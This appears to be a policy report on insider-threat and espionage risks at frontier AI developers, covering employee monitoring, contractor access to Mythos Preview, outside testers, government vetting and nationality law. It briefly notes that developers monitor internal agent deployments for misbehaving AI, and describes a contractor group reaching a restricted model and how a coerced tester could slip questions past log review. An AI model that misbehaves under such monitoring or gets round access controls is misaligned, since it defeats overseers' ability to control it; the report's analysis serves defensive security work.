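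In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip, rather than from its own monitoring, that a few contractors had got hold of a key to its models and used Mythos Preview outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

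### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Much less is public about how these companies manage their own staff. The clearest evidence of Google's practice is still its handling of Ding in 2023.

Google DeepMind told members of the US House of Representatives in 2023 that it was reconsidering how to publish and share its research because of how China might use it. The Washington Times (2024) reports this alongside criticism from Gladstone AI, which advises the US government and had interviewed people at leading developers. Gladstone heard that some employees took their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work. At one company, a security official reportedly dismissed the danger of Chinese theft because no comparable Chinese model had appeared. This is poor reasoning, since a thief has good reason to hide a stolen model. Gladstone would not say which companies its findings came from, so they are not evidence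 against any particular one. Google DeepMind responded that it took safety seriously but gave no details of its controls.

The main public evidence of how xAI deals with its own staff is a lawsuit in which it accused an engineer of taking confidential files to OpenAI. To bring that claim, xAI must have looked into what the departing engineer took, but the lawsuit doesn't show whether it has a programme that would catch someone who stays. On Meta, the Journal's report says only that it employs many foreign nationals, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do, and that the leading companies have hired thousands of people quickly. Neither fact shows how Meta vets employees, limits their access or monitors them.

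### Open research and need-to-know

AI research grew out of universities, where people talk freely about their work. According to Reuters, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that openness to attract staff and encourage breakthroughs. Compartmentalisation works against this, as the example of Dr Chen showed. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that security can seem to be in tension with a company's other goals. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that competition is so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from the country's greatest adversaries.

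Openness also helps employees notice when something is wrong. The two people who warned OpenAI's executives about the model tests could do so only because they knew how the company was running them. Far fewer people would have known if OpenAI had strictly limited that information to those who needed it for their work.

Anthropic gives every full-time employee the full version of its roadmap. According to a 2026 Anthropic risk report, the company's technical employees can generally read the passages removed from the report's public version. The company also asks internal and external reviewers whether each removal was appropriate. These practices make it harder for management to use secrecy as an excuse for withholding an embarrassing finding.

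The same practice weakens protection against insiders. Anthropic removes some passages from the public roadmap to keep details of its current defences from attackers, but an intelligence service that has recruited even one full-time employee can probably read those passages. Anthropic could reduce this danger by restricting details of security controls to the people who run them, while still sharing findings about its models widely. Most employees don't need to know what triggers an alarm to judge whether the company is being honest about its models.

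Anthropic has begun to study how much security would slow research. In May 2026 the company doubted that it could move its work to isolated networks within one or two years. By October it had built small prototype environments to find out how much isolation would reduce productivity, though they lacked the physical security that a real version would need. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The October update gives no figure for the productivity loss. DePue's argument would look much weaker if the loss were 5% than if it were 50%.

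OpenAI's handling of o1 suggests a compromise, in which a company restricts access to one important project and leaves the rest fairly open. This is less of a burden than separating everyone, but it requires managers to know in advance which project will matter most, and to move people in and out of it without spreading its secrets.

### AI search tools

Large companies have long relied on most employees not knowing where to find sensitive information. According to Reuters, OpenAI's shared repository was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now search that much material. Suppose an engineer has access to 20,000 internal documents, and a few of them together explain a secret training method. Someone who skimmed 100 documents a day would need 200 working days to get through them. An AI agent could do it in a small fraction of that time and piece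 together the method.

Such a tool can do this without breaking any access rule, by searching everything the employee is already allowed to open. Overly broad permissions that did little harm when searching was slow therefore become much more dangerous, and companies have a stronger reason to remove them before introducing the tool.

Staff can also use the tools to learn about people. Alfozan allegedly asked OpenAI's internal tool about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which colleagues were most likely to meet its ministers. Each fact might have seemed harmless to the person who wrote it down, but together they would help someone decide which meeting to record or whom to approach.

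Searching through a tool helps the defender because a typed question can leave a record, while a question asked in person usually doesn't. Developers are already extending this kind of monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an expansion to most internal use of AI agents, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company monitors all internal deployments of its frontier models that use tools. Both companies are mainly looking for misbehaving AI, but records of an agent's actions would often also show what an employee had asked it to do.

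Deciding which questions are suspicious is difficult. An employee preparing for a meeting with a Saudi ministry might ask everything that Alfozan allegedly asked. The monitor would need information showing that his job on the product team gave him no reason to ask those questions, or a way to check with someone who knew. A company could also have the tool prompt employees for a reason when they ask about executives' movements or a project far from their own. This would take honest employees a few seconds and give investigators a stated reason to check.

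### Did OpenAI's programme do its job?

After the arrest, OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company's recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job: identifying risks and responding decisively". There is good evidence of a decisive response, since the FBI arrested Alfozan nine days after staff found the recorder, before he could fly to Riyadh. Outsiders had to tell OpenAI about the SweetSpecter emails and the flaw that Hacktron exploited, but its own staff found the recorder.

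The evidence for detection is weaker. It is unclear from public accounts whether a planned search uncovered the recorder or someone happened to look behind the television, and only a planned search would be evidence that the programme worked. The room also had no camera until after the discovery, and no public account suggests that Alfozan's earlier visits to the area or his alleged questions to the AI tool raised an alarm. The visits alone probably didn't warrant one, since people often walk past conference rooms.

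Prosecutors reported finding 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices but haven't publicly dated them, so it is also unclear how long the recording had gone on. If they span several months, the programme missed a lot before it found anything.

Missed recorders can greatly change how a single discovery should be judged. Suppose a good programme finds a hidden recorder 80% of the time and a poor one 30% of the time, mostly by luck. Someone who initially thinks OpenAI's programme is equally likely to be good or poor, and then learns that it found the only recorder there was, should raise the chance that it is good to about 73% (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3)). If the programme had already missed four others, that chance would fall below 2%, because a good programme is much less likely than a poor one to miss four recorders and then find the fifth (0.2⁴ × 0.8 ≈ 0.0013, compared with 0.7⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 0.072).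 These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that each recorder was equally hard to find.

Outside critics have also claimed too much. Randy Watt, whose company sells security assessments, told the Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", but the Journal's report gives no basis for that number. Several former employees told Reuters that the recorder hadn't surprised them, but this reflects the company's reputation among people who left more than the number of devices it missed. The dates of the 540 recordings would be much better evidence, and the trial may make them public.

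## Controls on outside testers and early-access partners

An AI company can search its own offices and read its employees' access logs, but it can't search the universities and banks where people use models it won't sell to the public. Developers and testers haven't agreed on who should keep that access secure. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, consulted 39 experts for the British defence think tank RUSI and found no widely accepted standard. They assign some security measures to developers, some to evaluators and some to both. Google supported the project and has an interest in how much outsiders can ask to see.

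The study sorts access by depth. With black-box access, a tester questions a model and sees only its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, or permission to retrain it on the tester's own data. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, the training data and the company's documents on design and security. The risk also depends on safeguards, because a black-box tester of a model without them can get answers that the public version would refuse to give.

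### Anthropic's partners

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with nearly 50 partner organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. It invited about 150 more in June, bringing Project Glasswing to about 200 partners. If 20 people at each partner use the model, about 4,000 people outside Anthropic have early access.

When Anthropic approves a bank for access to Mythos, it learns little about the analysts who will log in. The bank is better placed to notice an analyst's new debt or grievance, but it has less reason than Anthropic to worry about what the analyst might give away. It would suffer if a foreign intelligence service learned of flaws in its own software, but would lose little if the analyst used Mythos to find flaws in somebody else's.

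Anthropic wrote that it withheld the model because of a large increase in capabilities. The software developer Daniel Stenberg called this an "amazingly successful marketing stunt", Gizmodo reports. If he is right, a spy would gain less from a partner's account than Anthropic's caution suggests.

#### Misuse through a contractor

A small group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview continuously since its release, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2026) on 23 April. The group misused access at an Anthropic contractor, where one member worked. It guessed where the model was located from knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, a start-up that helps companies train AI.

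Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic at first confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor. This appears to be the incident that Anthropic later contained within 90 minutes of receiving a tip. Neither account suggests that a state was involved, but an intelligence service that recruited the contractor could have gained access the same way and would have had good reason to keep it secret.

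An earlier leak was much harder to repair than the unauthorised access to Mythos, which Anthropic could cut off. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without restricting access to the underlying software and weights. The full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta could not retrieve the copies. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure, which describes Meta's mistake better than the act of whoever uploaded the files.

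### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI's Daybreak program gives approved customers models that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. OpenAI launched it in May 2026 and added two tiers in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and sorting reported flaws. Daybreak Red also covers penetration testing and developing working exploits. GPT-6 Cyber is available only through Daybreak Red, and customers need further approval to use it.

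OpenAI reviews every application, and paying for a contract doesn't guarantee a place. According to OpenAI's programme guide as of late November, individuals who want Blue access must verify their identity and register a physical security key. OpenAI gave individuals who already had access until 1 October to meet these requirements, so some had evidently been using the programme without a key.

OpenAI approves organisations for Red, and each organisation's administrators choose which employees may use the models. Individuals can't apply, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. OpenAI promises "stronger verification" for Red but doesn't explain in the guide whether it checks individual employees. The most detailed published checks therefore apply to the lower tier.

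Daybreak users work remotely. Approved organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's API must connect from IP addresses on an agreed list. This hinders a thief with a stolen access key, but doesn't stop an employee recruited as a spy, who can connect from an approved address. Approval doesn't include zero data retention, a separate arrangement under which OpenAI keeps no record of a customer's requests, so OpenAI should normally have records to examine if it suspects misuse. Customers may not resell their access or share it with outsiders.

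The guide contains no procedure for ending access when an employee leaves or a project finishes. An administrator can remove someone, but has to remember to do it. Hurel and colleagues list access that outlasts its purpose among the main security risks, since no one expects activity on a forgotten account or would notice if someone else took it over.

OpenAI was more selective with Astra. In September it gave a small group of "alpha testers" access to the model's full cyber capabilities. The group included people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, among them the US government and companies already in the trusted-access programme. OpenAI declined to name the organisations to Fortune (2026) and has published nothing comparable to the Daybreak guide on how it vetted the testers. It planned to extend these capabilities to Daybreak Blue afterwards, but by late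 November only Red customers had them.

### Government testers

Governments can vet their testers and have them work in secure government buildings. The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had given the institute versions of its models that don't refuse harmful requests, along with internal information about its safeguards. A spy at the institute could therefore learn what a model can do and how its developer tries to prevent misuse.

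Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, has agreements with all five leading American developers. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) adds that developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements support testing in classified environments. In those environments, the government rather than the developer clears the testers, and federal insider-threat rules apply to the network. But the agreements also let evaluators from other agencies take part, which gives more people access.

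#### The executive order of 2 June 2026

A second American arrangement is President Trump's executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which told officials to design a framework for developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain models for 30 days before release. The order makes this access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that Trump had withdrawn an earlier version over concerns that it could make American companies less competitive.

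Officials finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Most public details come from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), who said the framework covers only closed models, which would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit near-final versions instead of early ones.

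Employees would also have limited access during the 30 days, but Axios doesn't specify whose employees. A limit on government staff would be an ordinary need-to-know rule, but a limit on the developer's staff would interrupt the internal use that gives most of them early access.

The framework also gives "trusted partners" access before the public. Axios' sources didn't know who would qualify, or whether foreign governments could. Each partner would need its own insider-risk programme for the protections to work.

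Collecting models from several companies also creates a new target for spies. If the five developers each submitted four models a year for 30 days, the government would hold an average of 1.6 unreleased models at a time (5 × 4 × 30 ÷ 365). An intelligence service with one source among the evaluators could learn about every leading American developer without recruiting anyone at the companies.

### Independent and embedded evaluators

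Private evaluators usually have less protection than government testers and depend more on the developer. METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release and worked under a confidentiality agreement. It disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR. Such a review can prevent secrets from being published, but it also gives the company a chance to soften criticism.

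Developers that sign the European code of practice commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to internal components and to model versions without safeguards. The code doesn't define "sufficient", so a developer can cite security to justify offering very little.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who work within the company but answer to an outside organisation. An embedded evaluator could check whether staff follow the company's published rules, which a tester with a remote account can't see. But to someone recruiting insiders, an embedded evaluator would be nearly as useful as an employee. If one evaluator worked at both companies, a single recruitment could expose both. Assigning different evaluators to each company would reduce this risk, though the outside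 organisation would still need to keep their notes separate.

### One coerced tester under three arrangements

Suppose a developer has hired a security researcher for 15 working days to test a new model's hacking skills. An intelligence service threatens her relatives, and she agrees to pass on what she can. How much the service gains depends on how she does the testing.

| Arrangement | What she can pass on | Main obstacle | What the service gains |
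|---|---|---|---|
| Logged remote use of the public version | Ordinary answers, her login, staff contacts | The model refuses dangerous requests | A few weeks' notice of what the model can do |
| Remote use of an unsafeguarded model | Exploits and other restricted answers | Reviewers may notice unusual questions | Help it can use at once |
| On-site access to internal systems | Design knowledge, test results, details of safeguards | She can't easily take files out | Knowledge that helps with future models and attacks |

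If a tester has early access only to the version that will be released publicly, an intelligence service gets little from her access that it couldn't buy on release day. Her contacts may be more useful to it than the model's answers, because it could write to the company's staff from her real email account. That would be more convincing than the false identities that attackers have used against security researchers. Hurel and colleagues likewise warn that access that seems low-risk can help attackers get something more serious.

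If she has access to an unsafeguarded model, the service can give her questions to ask it. Suppose she asks 400 questions a day, or 6,000 in total, and 120 of them come from the service. If the developer reviews a random 5% of the log, it will almost certainly read at least one of the 120 (1 − 0.95¹²⁰ ≈ 99.8%). But the reviewer may not recognise it, because the tester's job is to ask for exploits and the service's questions look much like her own. If reviewers recognise only one in 50 of the service's questions they read, the chance of catching her falls to about 11% (1 − 0.999¹²⁰).

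The developer could improve its chance of catching her by having her file a test plan in advance. If reviewers who compared her questions with the plan recognised one in five, that chance would rise to about 70% (1 − 0.99¹²⁰). These recognition rates are invented, but they show why a complete log may provide little protection when nobody knows what an honest tester would have asked.

When a tester spying for an intelligence service works on site, she can read how the company trained the model and how it watches for misuse. The company can keep her phone outside and block copying, so each evening she can take home only what she remembers. She could easily remember a single training technique, but probably not a long exploit. The service also can't use her to query the model and get answers within minutes. If the physical controls fail, though, the service could get the model's weights, a far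 greater loss than anything she could obtain remotely.

An intelligence service in a hurry would probably prefer a tester to have a remote account without safeguards, while one that wanted to improve its own country's models would prefer her to work on site. Moving all testing into the developer's building would make exploits harder to pass on, but it might expose testers to much more of the developer's design knowledge unless the developer kept them away from systems they didn't need for their work.

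### Secure testing and independent testing

Measures that would catch a coerced researcher also give the developer power over honest ones. A developer that has the test plan knows what its model has to pass and could train the model on the test questions. Exposure can spoil a test even if nobody intends to cheat. OpenAI, for example, was concerned that ExploitBench had leaked into Astra's training data. The developer can also end an evaluator's access for publishing unwelcome results.

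Restricting testers to black-box access protects more secrets but makes the tests worse. Testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and without knowing how a model works, they may misunderstand why it behaved as it did. They might then miss a dangerous capability that a foreign service with a stolen copy would later find. Hurel and colleagues describe a standoff in which developers restrict access for security reasons and evaluators lack the information they need.

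An outside custodian, such as a university or government body, could ease the problem with test plans. The tester would give the plan to the custodian, which would compare it with the log and tell the developer only about questions that didn't fit. The developer would still have to show the custodian the log, and the custodian would need vetted staff of its own.

Government testers depend less on a developer's goodwill, but they aren't independent of the government. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as head of CAISI after four days. White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company, according to Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. The concern about a conflict of interest may have been legitimate, but testers who saw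 this happen may hesitate to clear a model from a company the government dislikes.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics and into national security. The unpublished American framework is a good example. The government could publish which kinds of partner qualify for early access without helping spies much.

#### Small evaluators

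Independent testing also suffers if only large organisations can afford the security. Suppose adequate protection requires three specialists at $250,000 a year each. An evaluator with five researchers could hardly afford $750,000 a year, but ten evaluators sharing a secure facility and its staff would pay $75,000 each. The facility would attract intelligence services for the same reason as the government's collection of models, so it would have to keep the evaluators' projects separate.

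A developer could instead lend a small evaluator locked-down laptops or a room in the developer's building. This costs the evaluator almost nothing but leaves the developer in control of the tools. A third approach is to reduce what the evaluator has to protect. CAISI is working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping the data confidential, according to Edwards. An evaluator that can run a test without holding the developer's secrets needs less security and has less to leak.

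*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions, and suggests letting bodies such as universities help decide who qualifies. This would support independence by making it harder for a developer to exclude its critics. However, the proposal was designed for research on deployed systems, and a university qualified to assess research may be poor at judging whether an applicant is under pressure from a foreign state.

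The expense is also easier to justify if it rises with the danger. Hurel and colleagues recommend measures proportionate to the level of access, including time limits and restricting people to the access their work requires. Someone who tests the public version probably needs little more than a hardware key and an account that expires. The developer can then reserve expensive controls for the few people who use unsafeguarded models or see internal systems.

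### Whether to publish testers' names

OpenAI won't name the organisations that first tested Astra's full capabilities, but it does name companies in Daybreak, a separate programme for partners that build products on its models. The Daybreak partner page also quotes executives from these companies, including a senior manager at Akamai. These executives may never use the restricted models themselves, but a recruiter can still use their names to work out which companies to look at.

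Keeping testers' names secret means an intelligence service has to approach more people to find them, which makes it more likely that someone will report an approach. Suppose ten testers are among 200 people with the right expertise, and each person has a 5% chance of reporting an approach. With a published list, a service can reach five testers by approaching five people, and the chance of at least one report is about 23%. Without the list, it has to approach about 100 people on average to reach five testers, and the chance of a report rises to about 99% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Secrecy helps less if the field is so small that people can guess who the testers are, or if testers mention the work on their professional profiles.

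Publishing testers' names lets the public check their qualifications and financial ties. A developer could publish the evaluating organisation's name with the results and give the individuals' names to a regulator, which could check for conflicts of interest. It could also delay publishing the testers' names until their accounts have closed. An intelligence service could then no longer use those accounts, but it could still ask the testers what they remember or wait for the developer to rehire them.

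## Vetting by governments, nationality rules and whistleblowing

An AI company can check an applicant's degree and references, but it can't find out whether a foreign intelligence officer has been trying to meet the applicant. A government may know this from its own intelligence work. Since June 2026, US policy has been to offer AI companies help with vetting, though the offer has had few publicly known results.

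### What the US government has offered

Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gives senior defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence and making data centres more secure.

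"Assisting" could mean that an agency advises a company on how to interview applicants, checks names against intelligence files, or sponsors employees for security clearances. These differ greatly in how much the government learns about a company's staff and how much influence it gains over hiring. The public text doesn't make clear which is meant, but a classified annex due by early September may.

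The 120 days ended on 3 October. By late November, no agency had publicly described a vetting partnership with an AI company. That is weak evidence that none exists, because both sides would have good reason to keep one secret.

The later measures that are public have little to do with vetting. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. (In September he ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and for now the two mean the same thing, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).) The force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says its reported charter also includes the question of whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence,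 chairs the force, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, is one of the vice chairs. Their two offices set most of the standards for vetting federal employees, so the force would have the right people to design a vetting scheme for AI companies.

The Justice Department created an internal task force in a memorandum issued on 13 October, the day it announced the charge against Alfozan, and made the memorandum public on 5 November. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the memorandum refers to a presidential mandate that American leadership in AI be "safeguarded against compromise". That phrase isn't in the public text of NSPM-11, so it probably comes from another document, perhaps the charter of the Super Intelligence Force. The task force will coordinate investigations and write guidance on how prosecutors should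 judge companies' compliance measures. Its six listed tasks don't include vetting, but a company that expects prosecutors to examine its controls after a theft has a reason to improve them beforehand.

The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September mainly covers how models behave, such as preventing them from hacking, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

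Government help with vetting may not stay voluntary. NSPM-11 also calls for a reserve of AI specialists from outside government to help with national security work when needed. The law firm's earlier *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) asks whether taking part will come to be expected of those who do business with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. A company that sells its models to the Pentagon might similarly find it awkward to refuse an offer to check its staff.

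### Security clearances for AI researchers

A security clearance is a government's decision that someone may see classified information. American applicants list their foreign contacts, travel, debts and past employers, and investigators check the answers and interview people who know them. Automated checks of criminal and financial records then continue for as long as they hold the clearance. RAND's security levels for algorithmic insights require cleared staff only at level 5, but some people want clearances much sooner. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called for them in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), along with constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

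The best argument for clearances is that investigators can see records that a private employer can't. A researcher can keep a clearance when changing companies, so a five-person evaluation group wouldn't have to pay for its own investigation. Cleared staff can also read the classified warnings that Gekker and colleagues want the government to share with AI companies.

Alfozan's case shows what a clearance investigation might add. He said in a September podcast interview that he travelled to Saudi Arabia three or four times a year and advised start-ups there, according to Outlook India's *Former OpenAI Engineer Accused Of Secretly Recording Meetings*. Investigators would have asked about both. But OpenAI could have asked too, and many innocent employees with family abroad would give similar answers.

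The first of four main objections is that clearances don't reliably stop spies. Aldrich Ames and Ana Montes both held clearances, as did more than half of the spies in Herbig's latest group when they began spying. These cases leave out the people whom vetting deterred or turned away, so they don't prove that vetting is useless, but they do show that a company shouldn't relax its other controls once its staff are cleared.

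Clearances are also slow. In 2024 the US government took about eight months on average to process a top-secret case. That is longer than Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally before announcing it, and longer than OpenAI did with GPT-4. A researcher hired to work on the next model might receive a clearance after its release. Outside testers who work for three weeks would need to hold clearances already when a developer decided to use them.

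American clearances are normally open only to citizens. Alfozan, a permanent resident, would not have qualified, and neither would many of his most trustworthy colleagues. The citizenship rule is partly a policy choice. Britain's standard clearance for secret material depends less on citizenship than on how long someone has lived in the country, normally about five years, because investigators need a history they can check. An American scheme for AI companies could also use a residence rule.

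The objection about power is harder to answer, because a government that decides who may work on advanced models can use that decision for other purposes, and people who lose a clearance have little recourse. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employment appeals board could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. Anthropic has particular cause for concern. Nguyen and Horowitz recount in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the company refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, doubts that people will trust the Trump White House to carry out even the sensible parts of the memorandum. If Anthropic's researchers needed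 clearances, another dispute with the government might put their jobs at risk.

The two sides disagree more about the government's good faith than about the danger from spies. People who trust officials to use clearances only for security will see the delay and the citizenship rule as problems to fix, but people without that trust will think a faster and broader scheme makes things worse.

A narrower arrangement would keep most of the benefit. The company could send the government only the names of people who can copy model weights or use unsafeguarded models, perhaps 50 out of 3,000 employees. The government would report any specific security concern, the company would decide what to do about it, and the employee could appeal to someone independent of both. This vetting wouldn't allow anyone to read classified warnings, but a few security staff with clearances could read them. The rest of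 the staff would be exempt, which matters because the clearance rules would mostly affect foreigners.

Vetting is not among the ten priorities that the experts in Gekker and colleagues' study scored as most important, so they seem to have considered it less urgent than other work.

### Where leading AI researchers come from

MacroPolo's figure of 38% for China-educated researchers in the United States comes from papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It is the share of authors at American institutions who took their first degrees in China. Another 37% took theirs in the United States, so graduates of Chinese universities were narrowly the largest group. In 2019 the shares were 27% for China and 31% for the United States.

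These figures are the best available, but they are four years old and don't measure nationality. They classify researchers by where they went to college, so a Chinese citizen who studied in Ohio counts as American, and a naturalized US citizen who studied in Beijing counts as Chinese. Conference papers also represent universities better than they represent companies that keep their best techniques secret. Still, the share at leading companies may well be similar. Seven of the 11 researchers Meta named to its new superintelligence laboratory in mid-2025 were born in China, according to the New York Times.

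The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 of them were still at American institutions in 2025.

### What an employer may do about nationality

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by national origin, which includes birthplace and ancestry. A company therefore can't reject someone because they were born in Shanghai, or subject only its Chinese-born staff to extra checks because it thinks they are more likely to be spies. The law protects both naturalised citizens and visa holders.

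The Immigration and Nationality Act separately prohibits discrimination by citizenship status in hiring and firing. It protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents. It doesn't protect people on temporary work visas in the same way, so a company may refuse to sponsor any visas. But a company that sponsored French researchers and refused equally qualified Chinese ones would probably be breaking Title VII.

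Both laws make exceptions when the government imposes the restriction. Under Title VII, an employer may turn down someone who hasn't met a national security requirement that a statute or executive order sets for the job. The immigration law lets an employer require citizenship when another law, an executive order or a government contract demands it. A company therefore can't adopt a citizens-only rule for its commercial models on its own, but Congress or the president could impose one. NSPM-11 offers help to willing companies but doesn't impose such a rule, so a company that used that help to screen out Chinese staff probably couldn't rely on the memorandum as a defence.

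US export-control law treats showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. An employer may therefore need a licence to show a Chinese engineer a design that an American colleague can read freely. Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum don't count as foreign for this purpose, and published research is exempt. OpenAI would have needed no licence to show controlled technology to Alfozan.

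Export controls may not cover much of what AI companies want to protect. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control the export of weights from the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Companies have to work out case by case whether a technique or hardware design needs a licence.

Companies can also face discrimination claims if they screen staff too strictly. General Motors combined its export-control checks with its checks on the right to work, and demanded extra documents from permanent residents. In 2023 it agreed to pay a $365,000 penalty to settle the Justice Department's claim that this was discrimination. It is safer to ask everyone in a sensitive role the same questions about outside jobs, payments from foreign governments, and companies they own. These questions concern what people do, and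 a false answer is itself a reason for an investigation. If asked, Ding would have had to disclose his two Chinese companies or lie about them.

### The argument over nationality

The strongest reason to treat nationality as relevant is that some governments threaten people's families. In 2017, people working for the Chinese government brought an elderly man from China to New Jersey to press his son, a former official, to return. In 2023, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over the campaign against the family. The campaign was meant to bring back a fugitive, not to steal technology, but the same threat would work on an engineer. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires citizens to support intelligence work. An engineer with no relatives in China is less exposed to this kind of pressure, though they may still have other motives, such as greed or resentment.

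When the US Department of Justice announced Alfozan's arrest, FBI Director Kash Patel called protecting American AI "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities". He gave no figures on who spies for whom, and the man arrested was Saudi. Coxon has also called for stricter vetting, although he gave no evidence for his estimate that Chinese spies work at OpenAI and Anthropic.

These arguments support asking about pressure on relatives, and helping people who face it, more than they support excluding a nationality. The risk also extends to citizens. A naturalised American may have parents in China, while a Chinese citizen's close family may all live in California. Many past spies were citizens of the country they spied on, and an intelligence service that can't place one of its own nationals in a company can pay someone else. Even if Chinese staff were five times as likely as their colleagues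 to be spying, nearly all of them would be innocent, because spies are rare.

The drawbacks of exclusion are easier to see. A rule that removed China-educated researchers from work on advanced models would affect more than a third of the leading people in the field. Some would go to China and take what they remember with them, which is the loss the rule was meant to prevent. A company could limit the damage by applying the rule only to the 50 people with access to weights, but if the same share of them were educated in China, it would still have to replace 19.

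Restrictions can also drive away people they don't cover. The physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and wrote on his website that Anthropic's public description of China as an adversarial nation accounted for about 40% of his decision. He moved to another American company, so the United States did not lose him. Colleagues who stay but feel under suspicion may be slower to report a strange email or a threat to their parents, and those reports are among the few ways to discover recruitment early.

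### What happened to scientists under the China Initiative

The United States has already tried a campaign aimed at one country, the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft. The department ended it in February 2022, after critics said it treated scientists of Chinese descent as suspects. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the academics charged were accused of hiding Chinese funding or positions, and prosecutors dropped several of these cases.

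Yu Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, published the best-known survey of its effects. Between December 2021 and March 2022 they heard from 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent who held faculty posts at American universities:

- 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers in the United States.
- 61% had thought about leaving the country.
- 45% of those who had previously won federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them.
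- 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

Together, the last two results suggest that the government was losing the work of people who wanted to do it. But the survey was voluntary, and professors who felt strongly were probably more likely to answer. The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many other professors avoid grant applications or think about moving abroad.

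In 2021, the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, and the University of Arizona surveyed 1,949 scientists at leading universities. About 51% of those of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 12% of the others. About 42% felt that the government had racially profiled them, compared with 9%. Scientists who felt profiled had more reason to respond, which could exaggerate the gap, but this is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

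Scientists who consider leaving may not leave, so Xie and colleagues also used the addresses on published papers to trace scientists of Chinese descent who moved from American institutions to foreign ones. They found that departures rose after 2018, though the pandemic, visa problems and better-funded Chinese universities could account for some of that rise.

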